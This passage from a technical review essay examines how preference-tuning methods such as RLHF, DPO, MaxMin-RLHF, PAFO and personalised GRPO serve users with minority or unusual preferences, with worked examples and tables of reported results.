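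Mao and colleagues gave the human judges different instructions. They defined verbosity as how *appropriate* the length and level of detail were, with penalties for answers that were too short or needlessly long. The judges' votes at 45° therefore measure something close to general quality, which makes them better evidence that RPS improved the answers but worse evidence about how the models serve an unusual taste for length.

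Mao and colleagues may have used the wrong reward model output to measure verbosity. They say they read it from the sixth output, but RLHFlow's card for the model lists verbosity as the fifth output and an overall quality score as the sixth. If their code matches their description, RPS selected answers for helpfulness and overall quality, with no reward for length. The comparison between the two methods would still be fair, because both used the same selection rule, but it would not test how well a model serves someone who wants long answers.

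### Strong majorities and fragile predictions

A theoretical result gives a better reason to expect surprises. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied what the Bradley-Terry model predicts about pairs of answers that nobody has compared. Suppose annotators compared A with C and C with B, but never A with B. The formula fills in the missing comparison by multiplying odds:

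$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} \times \frac{P(C \succ B)}{P(B \succ C)}$$

where ≻ means "preferred to". If 99% of annotators prefer A to C and 2% prefer C to B, the model predicts that 67% prefer A to B. Now suppose that small accidents of training change the first figure by about one percentage point. At 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. At 99.99%, it rises to 99.5% by the formula (the paper prints 96%). Two reward models that look almost the same on their training data can therefore disagree about whether the public is evenly split or nearly unanimous.

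This happens only near the extremes. When both known splits are even, a change of one point in either moves the prediction by about one point. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies that the prediction would move more than twice as fast as the first probability in about 7% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. Rare preferences make extreme splits more common, because an answer that only one annotator in 100 likes will lose most of its comparisons heavily. Distinguishing one dissenter in 100 from one in 10,000 takes hundreds of judgements of the same pair. Ten judgements, already a lot for preference data, would usually contain no dissenter in either case.

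To look for the effect in a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third, and included no comparisons between the first and the third. The trained model's preference between those two jumped from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after fairly small changes in the data. But some of the jumps occurred where the formula predicts little sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training were responsible.

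The experiment shows that the ranking of unseen options can be fragile, not that the answers get worse. Developers can partly avoid this fragility. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that a model of rankings of three or more options is less sensitive than a model of pairs, though such rankings cost more to collect. Developers could also weaken the strongest preferences in the data, though this would represent those preferences less accurately.

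### Unfamiliar tasks

Research on how models handle unfamiliar subject matter offers a rough parallel and reports absolute results. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two open models to summarise informal Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one, and the table shows how often it preferred the model's. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, and GRPO is a variant that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

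| Training on Reddit posts | Llama-3.1-8B, Reddit | Llama-3.1-8B, news | OLMo-3-7B, Reddit | OLMo-3-7B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 39.1% |
| Supervised only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

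After DPO, Llama's win rate was 32 points lower on news than on Reddit posts, but the base model already had a gap of 29 points. DPO raised the win rate on news by 22 points compared with supervised training alone, so users who wanted news summaries gained from the tuning, though less than users who wanted Reddit summaries. A similar pattern could easily hold for rare preferences, and comparing them with common ones would then make a smaller gain look like harm.

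The gap also varied in size and direction. Llama did better on news than on Reddit posts after PPO, while OLMo's win rates on the two were almost equal after DPO. When Karouzos and colleagues trained both models on answers to engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions, the gaps after preference tuning ranged from 7 points in favour of cooking to 5 points against it. So knowing that a task is unfamiliar isn't enough to predict how much worse a model will do on it.

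The cooking test also shows how an automated judge can miss a mismatch between an answer and what the user wanted. Someone asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey were there to flavour it. A model trained on engineers' preferences explained at length how the vegetables control fat, smoke and the risk of fire. Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge often rated such answers as helpful, although a cook might have wanted a different kind of explanation. An experiment on rare preferences that used the same kind of judge could miss declines in quality that users would notice.

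### Side effects of unusual requests

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly because it varies what the user asks for. The researchers had models rewrite news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. Each request specified changes to up to three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. People often want text that is more formal and longer, but seldom more formal and shorter, so benchmarks built from real conversations contain few requests of the second kind. Chang and colleagues therefore sampled requests evenly across the possible combinations.

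They measured each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 with fixed rules, such as a formula for reading difficulty, and calculated how far the rewritten text was from the request. They split this error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is changing the requested attributes too much or too little. A *side effect* is a change in a direction the user did not ask for. For example, a user might want formality to rise by 0.3 and everything else to stay the same. If the model raises both formality and reading difficulty by 0.2, the miscalibration is the one-third shortfall in formality, and the side effect is the 0.2 rise in reading difficulty.

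That is about what happened with Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model for which Chang and colleagues highlight results. Its median error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. The median sideways share of its movement was 0.718, where 0.707 means the model moved as far sideways as in the requested direction. Larger models were better at changing the requested attributes by the right amount, but neither larger nor newer models had much lower errors overall. OpenAI's GPT models, up to GPT-4.1, showed similar side effects. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models.

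These averages mix common and rare requests, so they can't show that rare ones fare worse, but they do suggest why rare ones might. Chang and colleagues think models may link some attributes because they occur together in ordinary text. A model that makes text harder to read whenever it makes it more formal will satisfy a user who wants formal, difficult prose but not one who wants formal, simple prose. This failure would be systematic, and a developer who knew about the link could predict it.

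Some of the error does vary by chance, though. Generating many versions and keeping the closest one helped, while instructions such as "don't change anything else" did not reliably help. So a model can often write a better version than the one it happens to give, and the quality of any single answer depends partly on chance. It is still unknown whether chance matters more for rare requests.

### Decline, variation and unpredictability

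"Degrade unpredictably" could describe several patterns, and a developer would respond to each differently. In a steady decline, quality falls by a foreseeable amount as preferences get farther from the training data. The smooth rise in the DPA model's win rates is consistent with a steady decline, so it does little to support a claim of unpredictability. However, even the decline is unproven, given the missing scores and the possible effect of variety.

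The evidence that quality varies between models is much stronger. RPS helped the DPA model considerably and the DPO model hardly at all, and the gap between Reddit posts and news depended on both the model and the training method. A developer can't assume that two models share the same weak spots, but testing each model separately may be enough to find them.

Performance on rare preferences is unpredictable only if it still varies widely after a developer has accounted for the model, the type of prompt and the distance from the training data. None of these studies shows such variation. Xu and Kankanhalli give a reason to expect it when majorities are very strong, but their experiment did not measure quality.

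A better test would train several DPA models that differ only in their training directions. One group would be trained on the original range of −45° to 0°, and another on a wider range of −75° to 45°. Researchers would then test both groups at angles that only the second had been trained on, including some that strongly favour brevity. Because both groups would be tested at the same angles, the difference in their scores would measure the effect of missing coverage without comparing scores across angles. People who hold these preferences should also judge the answers, since the reward model may be wrong. Wang and colleagues needed about 60 GPU hours for each round of DPA training, or 240 for all four rounds, so a university laboratory could afford to train several models.

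If the models with the narrower range lost 2 points at 10°, 4 at 20° and 6 at 30°, a developer would expect them to lose about 8 at 40°. If every copy lost close to 8, the decline would be steady and predictable. If DPA models lost 8 but models trained by another method consistently lost 2, the developer would have to measure each method separately. Mao and colleagues' description would be accurate if narrower-range copies that differed only in the random choices made during training lost between 0 and 20 points at 40°, while the copies with the wider range all scored about the same.

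## Whether minority users can be served better, and at what cost to others

Developers can change training to serve minority users better. Robust Preference Selection instead leaves training alone and only chooses among finished answers. How much changes to training hurt other users depends largely on whether the model can tell users apart. If it can, it can give each group a different kind of answer. Otherwise, everyone shares one default, and the model can only give the minority's preferred answer more often by giving the majority's less often.

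### Raising the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a model tuned on one pooled reward must fall short for a group with distinct preferences. They define a group's *alignment gap* as the amount by which the pooled model scores lower on that group's own objective than a model tuned for that group alone. With β as optimisation strength (the paper uses the opposite convention), the theorem says

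$$\text{gap}_u \ \ge\ c\,\beta^2\,\varepsilon_u\,(1-w_u)$$

Here *w*_u is the group's share of the pool, ε_u measures how much its choices differ from those of other groups, and *c* combines constants from the reward model and the objective. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the guaranteed gap for a 10% minority is nine times the guaranteed gap for the 90% majority. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it only rules out a gap of zero, so the minority may still get some benefit.

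In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while the minority wanted concise reviews and cared little about sentiment. A model tuned on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness, although a short, positive review would have suited both groups.

MaxMin-RLHF replaces the single reward model with several. A procedure called expectation-maximisation estimates which choices belong to the same group and fits a reward model *r*_u to each group. Training then maximises the objective of whichever group is worst off:

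$$\max_\pi \min_u \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) \Big\}$$

Chakraborty and colleagues report that this outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both of which are small by current standards.

The necklace question shows what users can lose under such a rule. Suppose 80% of users value a long answer at 10 and a short one at 0, the other 20% value them the opposite way, and everyone values a medium-length answer at 6.

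| What the model does | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the long answer | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Gives the long answer 80% of the time, the short one 20% | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Always gives the medium answer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Guesses each user's group, correctly 90% of the time | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without a KL penalty, a developer who maximises the average would always give the long answer, and one who maximises the worst group's value (the max-min rule) would always give the medium one. Out of every 100 users, the medium answer gives the 20 minority users a total of 120 more points and the other 80 users a total of 320 fewer. The max-min rule would still favour the medium answer if the minority were one user in a thousand. The rule also requires values to be comparable between people, and Shirali and colleagues showed that choices alone can't establish that they are.

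Guessing each user's group gives a higher average than always writing the long answer if more than 80% of the guesses are right. Both groups can therefore do well if the model has good information about the user.

### Learning each group's preferences separately

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea, called *preference-aware RLHF* (PA-RLHF). They programmed 60 simulated raters to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, with 20 raters in each group. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. An algorithm sorted this data into three clusters without using the group labels. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each cluster, using an approximation of the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

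Accuracy in predicting the choices of held-out raters rose from 46.9% to 67.9%. It rose for all three groups, from 56.2% to 63.5% for the group that the pooled model served best, and from 41.2% to 68.8% and from 40.3% to 73.1% for the other two. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

This is weak evidence about minorities. The paper calls one group the majority, but all three had 20 raters, so size can't explain why the pooled model served one of them better. The pooled model did no better overall than a coin flip, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. The test set had only about 15 raters, with roughly 80 comparisons per group, so chance could move each group's score by about 11 points. The overall gain is too large to be chance, but the change in the gap could be. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, and the researchers did not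 use them to tune a language model.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested groups of unequal size. They adapted two preference datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, there are three minority tastes, each held by 5% of users, and two majority tastes, held by 25% and 60%. The aim is a *Pareto improvement*, which helps at least one group and harms none. The method has three steps:

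1. Train a reward model on everyone's comparisons, with the user's identity and some of her past interactions as part of the input.
2. Copy this model and continue training the copy on minority users only, which makes it a specialist in their preferences.
3. Train one final model on everyone's comparisons. For each comparison, it learns from both the recorded choice and the score difference given by the model that specialises in that user's group.

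The loss in the last step is

$$L = a\,L_{\text{choices}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{specialist}}$$

where *a* sets the balance between the two signals. The developer needs group labels during training but not afterwards. The finished model still needs to know who the user is, so it may do less well for someone new.

The table shows how accurately different reward models predicted each group's choices. VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are existing methods that give a reward model information about the user. The reweighted version counts minority users' comparisons more heavily.

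| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, reweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

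On DSP, the pooled model predicted minority users' preferences correctly less than a third of the time, so it usually favored the answer they had rejected. P-RLHF more than doubled that accuracy with almost no loss for the majority. PAFO builds on P-RLHF and adds 4.7 points for minority users on Personal-LLM and 4.8 on DSP, with small gains for the majority. The PAFO paper's headline gains of 18.3 and 43.0 points are measured against the pooled model, so most of the improvement comes from using information about the user rather than from the new objective.

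The minority specialist, which lacks this balance, gained 13 points for the minority over P-RLHF on DSP but lost 29 for the majority, and overall accuracy fell from 77% to about 54%. Reweighting improved both groups' results on Personal-LLM, and the majority lost only 2 points on DSP.

Personalised reward models can also make things worse for minority users. On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO predicted these users' choices 6 and 23 points less accurately, respectively, than the pooled model did, even though they had more information about those users. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to common preferences still dominating training, and cite *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) for this concern.

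Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change the reinforcement learning step instead. Ordinary GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and scores each by how far its reward *R* is from their average, divided by their standard deviation. The personalised version, developed at Apple, uses the average μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all past rewards for the user's preference cluster *p*:

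$$A_p = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Suppose rewards in a cluster average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and four new answers earn 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34. Ordinary GRPO gives the best answer a score of 1.34, because that answer stands out among the four. The personalised version gives it 0.40, because that answer is only slightly better than usual for the cluster.

The paper argues that ordinary GRPO favours dominant preferences because it treats all rewards as if they came from one distribution. But in the paper's formulas, each set of answers is for one user, so the majority's higher rewards don't make a minority user's answers look worse. The formulas suggest that the main effect is on how strongly the model learns from each set of answers.

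The researchers tested the method on MovieLens, a dataset of about 6,000 people's film histories. Qwen3-8B had to predict which film each person would watch next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalised GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

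VPL was almost as accurate as personalised GRPO overall, but its accuracy gap between clusters was twice as large. Personalised GRPO narrowed the gap only slightly compared with ordinary GRPO, but average accuracy also rose, so the worst-served cluster probably gained. The paper also gives accuracies of 63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for the personalised version when the model chose among four films, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

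The method needs a cluster label for every user in training. When the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, the gains disappeared. The model was also tested on two writing tasks, reviewing a book and describing the music track a user would probably play next. An automated judge preferred the personalised version's text in every cluster on both tasks, but the book-review clusters were based only on star ratings, and people who give a book the same rating don't necessarily share a taste in writing.

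### Setting how often each view appears

When a model knows nothing about the user, a developer can still decide how often each kind of answer should appear. Xiao and colleagues' matching regularisation derives these shares from reward scores. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work from the shares of comparisons that each answer wins. Their central requirement, *population-proportional alignment*, is that

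$$\pi(y) \ge \alpha\, w(y)$$

where *w*(*y*) is the share of people who rank answer *y* first and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1, every answer appears exactly as often as people rank it first. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and Nash learning both fail this test even for a 51–49 split between two answers, because they always give the majority's choice.

Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal what share of users favours each answer. Suppose half of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the users in the first case and of nobody in the second, so no method that uses only the comparisons can give A the right share in both.

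The comparisons do, however, limit how many people can rank an answer first. Those people prefer it to every rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its smallest vote share against any rival. In the earlier population, 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, so the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C. These limits add up to 100%, as the true shares must, so they are the true shares. A perfectly proportional model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%, whereas RLHF and Nash learning each favour just one of them.

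Kim and colleagues' algorithm works out which shares are possible and then builds a model close to them. It needs no group labels or other information about users. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The limit on how often the group's favourite can appear is

$$\gamma_1 w + (1-\gamma_1)$$

where *w* is the group's true share. With γ₁ = 0.8, a 20% minority could never push its answer above 36%. Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on recommendation tasks and on language models, and added a setting that shifts the output from proportional shares towards the answer that beats every rival in a head-to-head vote.

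Proportional shares aren't always best for the minority. Nobody ranks the medium necklace answer first, so this rule guarantees it no share. In the table of necklace policies, a minority user gets a value of 2 from a proportional model and 6 from a model that always gives this compromise answer.

*Stance-distribution matching*, proposed by Dierking and colleagues, lets the developer choose the shares directly. The developer sets a target distribution *q* over perspectives, and training adds a penalty when the model's own distribution *p*_π differs from it:

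$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

A smaller η makes the penalty stronger. If *p*_RLHF is the distribution that ordinary tuning would produce, the best model gives perspective *s* a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

In the necklace example with a 60–40 vote and β = 5, ordinary tuning gives the short answer 12% of the time. Suppose the developer sets a target of 40%. With η = 5, the short answer appears 23% of the time, and with η = 1.25, about 33%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of different short answers, so the better ones remain more likely. If β rises without limit while η stays at 5, the short answer's share falls to about 8%, whereas under ordinary tuning it would fall to zero.

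The practical version uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen disagreement and another to rate each answer's position on it. It then compares the target with the combined ratings across all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a 60–40 target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. A user who asked the same question again might never see the alternative.

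The evidence for the method is preliminary. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two settings with Llama3-8B-SFT. They rewarded one side of a cultural-value question and set a target for a different question. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first question and closer to the target on the second. The method needs no data about users, but somebody has to choose the target. It also changes the model's default, which the recognition repair mostly left in place. As with matching, more majority users will get an answer they didn't want on the first try.

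### Learning from a small amount of minority data

Some methods build a separate model for each community. This takes nothing from other users but requires enough data from the community. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* starts with a reward model trained on broad preference data, then adapts it to people in one of seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It first removes comparisons in which the country's annotators agree with the global model, since these have little to teach it. It then gives less weight to the most extreme disagreements:

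$$W = \min\Big(\exp\big((r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})/T\big),\ 1\Big)$$

The scores *r* come from the global model, and *T* controls how sharply the weight falls. With *T* = 1, a choice that the global model gives a 45% probability has a weight of 0.82, and one it gives a 10% probability has a weight of 0.11.

The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for a small reward model from OpenAssistant. The last column covers only choices that contradict the global model, so the global model scores zero by definition.

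| Training on the country's data | All choices | Choices that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All comparisons, extremes weighted less | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtered comparisons, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtered and weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The full method beat ordinary training on the same country's data by 1.3 points. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, combining filtering and weighting did slightly worse than ordinary training. So the measured benefit over ordinary training on the country's data is small.

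Weighting also reduces the influence of the preferences that differ most from the mainstream. Used alone, it lowered accuracy on contradicting choices from 27.4% to 18.2%. The paper presents this as a safeguard, because extreme disagreements may reflect mistakes or harmful preferences, and a model that learns too much from them may serve the rest of the country badly. But the formula measures only disagreement, so a strong but harmless preference for religious consolation would lose influence in the same way as a preference for abuse.

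A community may not have enough annotators to supply even this much data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) uses 500 human judgements to label up to 50,000 new pairs of answers. The method relies on a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads an answer), which differ somewhat between answers people chose and answers they rejected. The researchers fit a simple classifier to these activations using the human judgements, label the new pairs with it, and then train on those labels with DPO or a similar method.

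On the HH dataset, the classifier was right for only 57–62% of pairs, so about 20,000 of the 50,000 labels would be wrong. The labels were still useful. The table compares two groups of models, one tuned with DPO on the 50,000 machine labels and the other tuned directly on the 500 human labels. An automated judge chose the better answer or declared a tie.

| Model | Machine-labelled version wins | Human-labelled version wins |
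|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% |

The model trained directly on human labels outperformed the machine-labelled one once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. A community that can collect a few thousand judgements may therefore do better to train on them directly, at least with DPO. With IPO, a variant of DPO that coped better with wrong labels, the machine-labelled model often matched or beat training on 50,000 human labels.

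However, these comparisons used mainstream preference datasets. Random labelling errors do less harm than a classifier that consistently mistakes a minority's preference for the majority's. The researchers also tested the method on PRISM, where the machine-labelled model matched or beat a fully supervised one in most configurations. But they judged answers by their similarity to reference texts and did not ask people from the communities concerned. In PRISM, the difference between chosen and rejected answers was clear in the activations of an untuned model but much weaker after standard tuning. A developer who wants to learn an unusual preference this way might therefore do better to start with a model that has not been preference-tuned.

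The method also can't teach a model to write a kind of answer that none of the 50,000 pairs contains.

### More data or a new objective

A remedy may appear to work because it uses more or better data, changes what the model learns from the data, or draws on more information about the user. Several of these experiments distinguish between two of the explanations, but none distinguishes among all three.

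The experiment with cultural reward models most clearly isolates the effect of the training data. The researchers kept 58% of each country's comparisons, chosen either at random or with their filter, and applied the same weighting to both sets. Average accuracy was 60.3% with random selection and 63.7% with the filter, compared with 61.1% for weighted training on all the data. The choice of comparisons therefore mattered more than their number. Galatolo and Beloucif's test with equal numbers of human labels likewise keeps DPO fixed and changes only the training data.

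Other experiments keep the data fixed and change the training. Personalised GRPO and ordinary GRPO used the same data and settings, and the test with random clusters shows that the gains depended on meaningful groups. For PAFO, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the extra round of training alone explained the improvement. They started the final model from the minority specialist, as PAFO does, but had it learn from the general model's scores for every user. Minority accuracy rose by only 1 point on Personal-LLM and didn't improve on DSP. Most of PAFO's gain over P-RLHF therefore came from using the specialist as the teacher for minority users.

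None of this shows whether a developer with a fixed budget should pay for more minority judgements or a better objective. To find out, researchers could train four reward models: one with the existing data and ordinary training, one with added minority data, one with PAFO, and one with both. If added data and PAFO each raised minority accuracy by 5 points but together raised it by only 6, they would be largely substitutes. If together they raised it by 10 or more, a developer would have reason to use both. The researchers should also recruit judges to rate the answers of language models tuned with each reward model, since a reward model can predict choices well and still lead to poor answers when a language model is tuned heavily to maximise its scores.

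### What remains untested in deployed models

Several of these methods have only produced better reward models. Researchers scored PA-RLHF, PAFO and the cultural reward models mainly on how well they predicted people's choices. The language models that researchers did tune mostly had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models are likely to have. Commercial developers also tune their models for coding, safety and other tasks, which could erase a gain for one minority.

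Scale also brings many more kinds of user. The five independent style choices in the earlier example make 32 groups, and only about 0.24% of users disagree with the default on all five. If the groups supplied comparisons in proportion to their size, 10,000 comparisons would include about 24 from these users, too few to train a specialist. Personalised GRPO had a similar problem with very large numbers of clusters, because the rarest clusters had too few examples. These methods are therefore more likely to help a minority of 5% than one of 0.2%, unless rare groups share tastes with larger ones.

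Reduced safety may be the least visible drawback of personalisation. Correctly predicting that a user likes insults raises a reward model's accuracy just as correctly predicting that she likes brevity does, so the accuracy figures for PAFO can't show whether personalisation makes a model less safe. The Apple researchers report that personalised GRPO did not reduce scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but MMLU doesn't test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. A developer would have to run safety tests separately for each group of users, including the smallest, because a model could remain safe on average while becoming less safe for one group.
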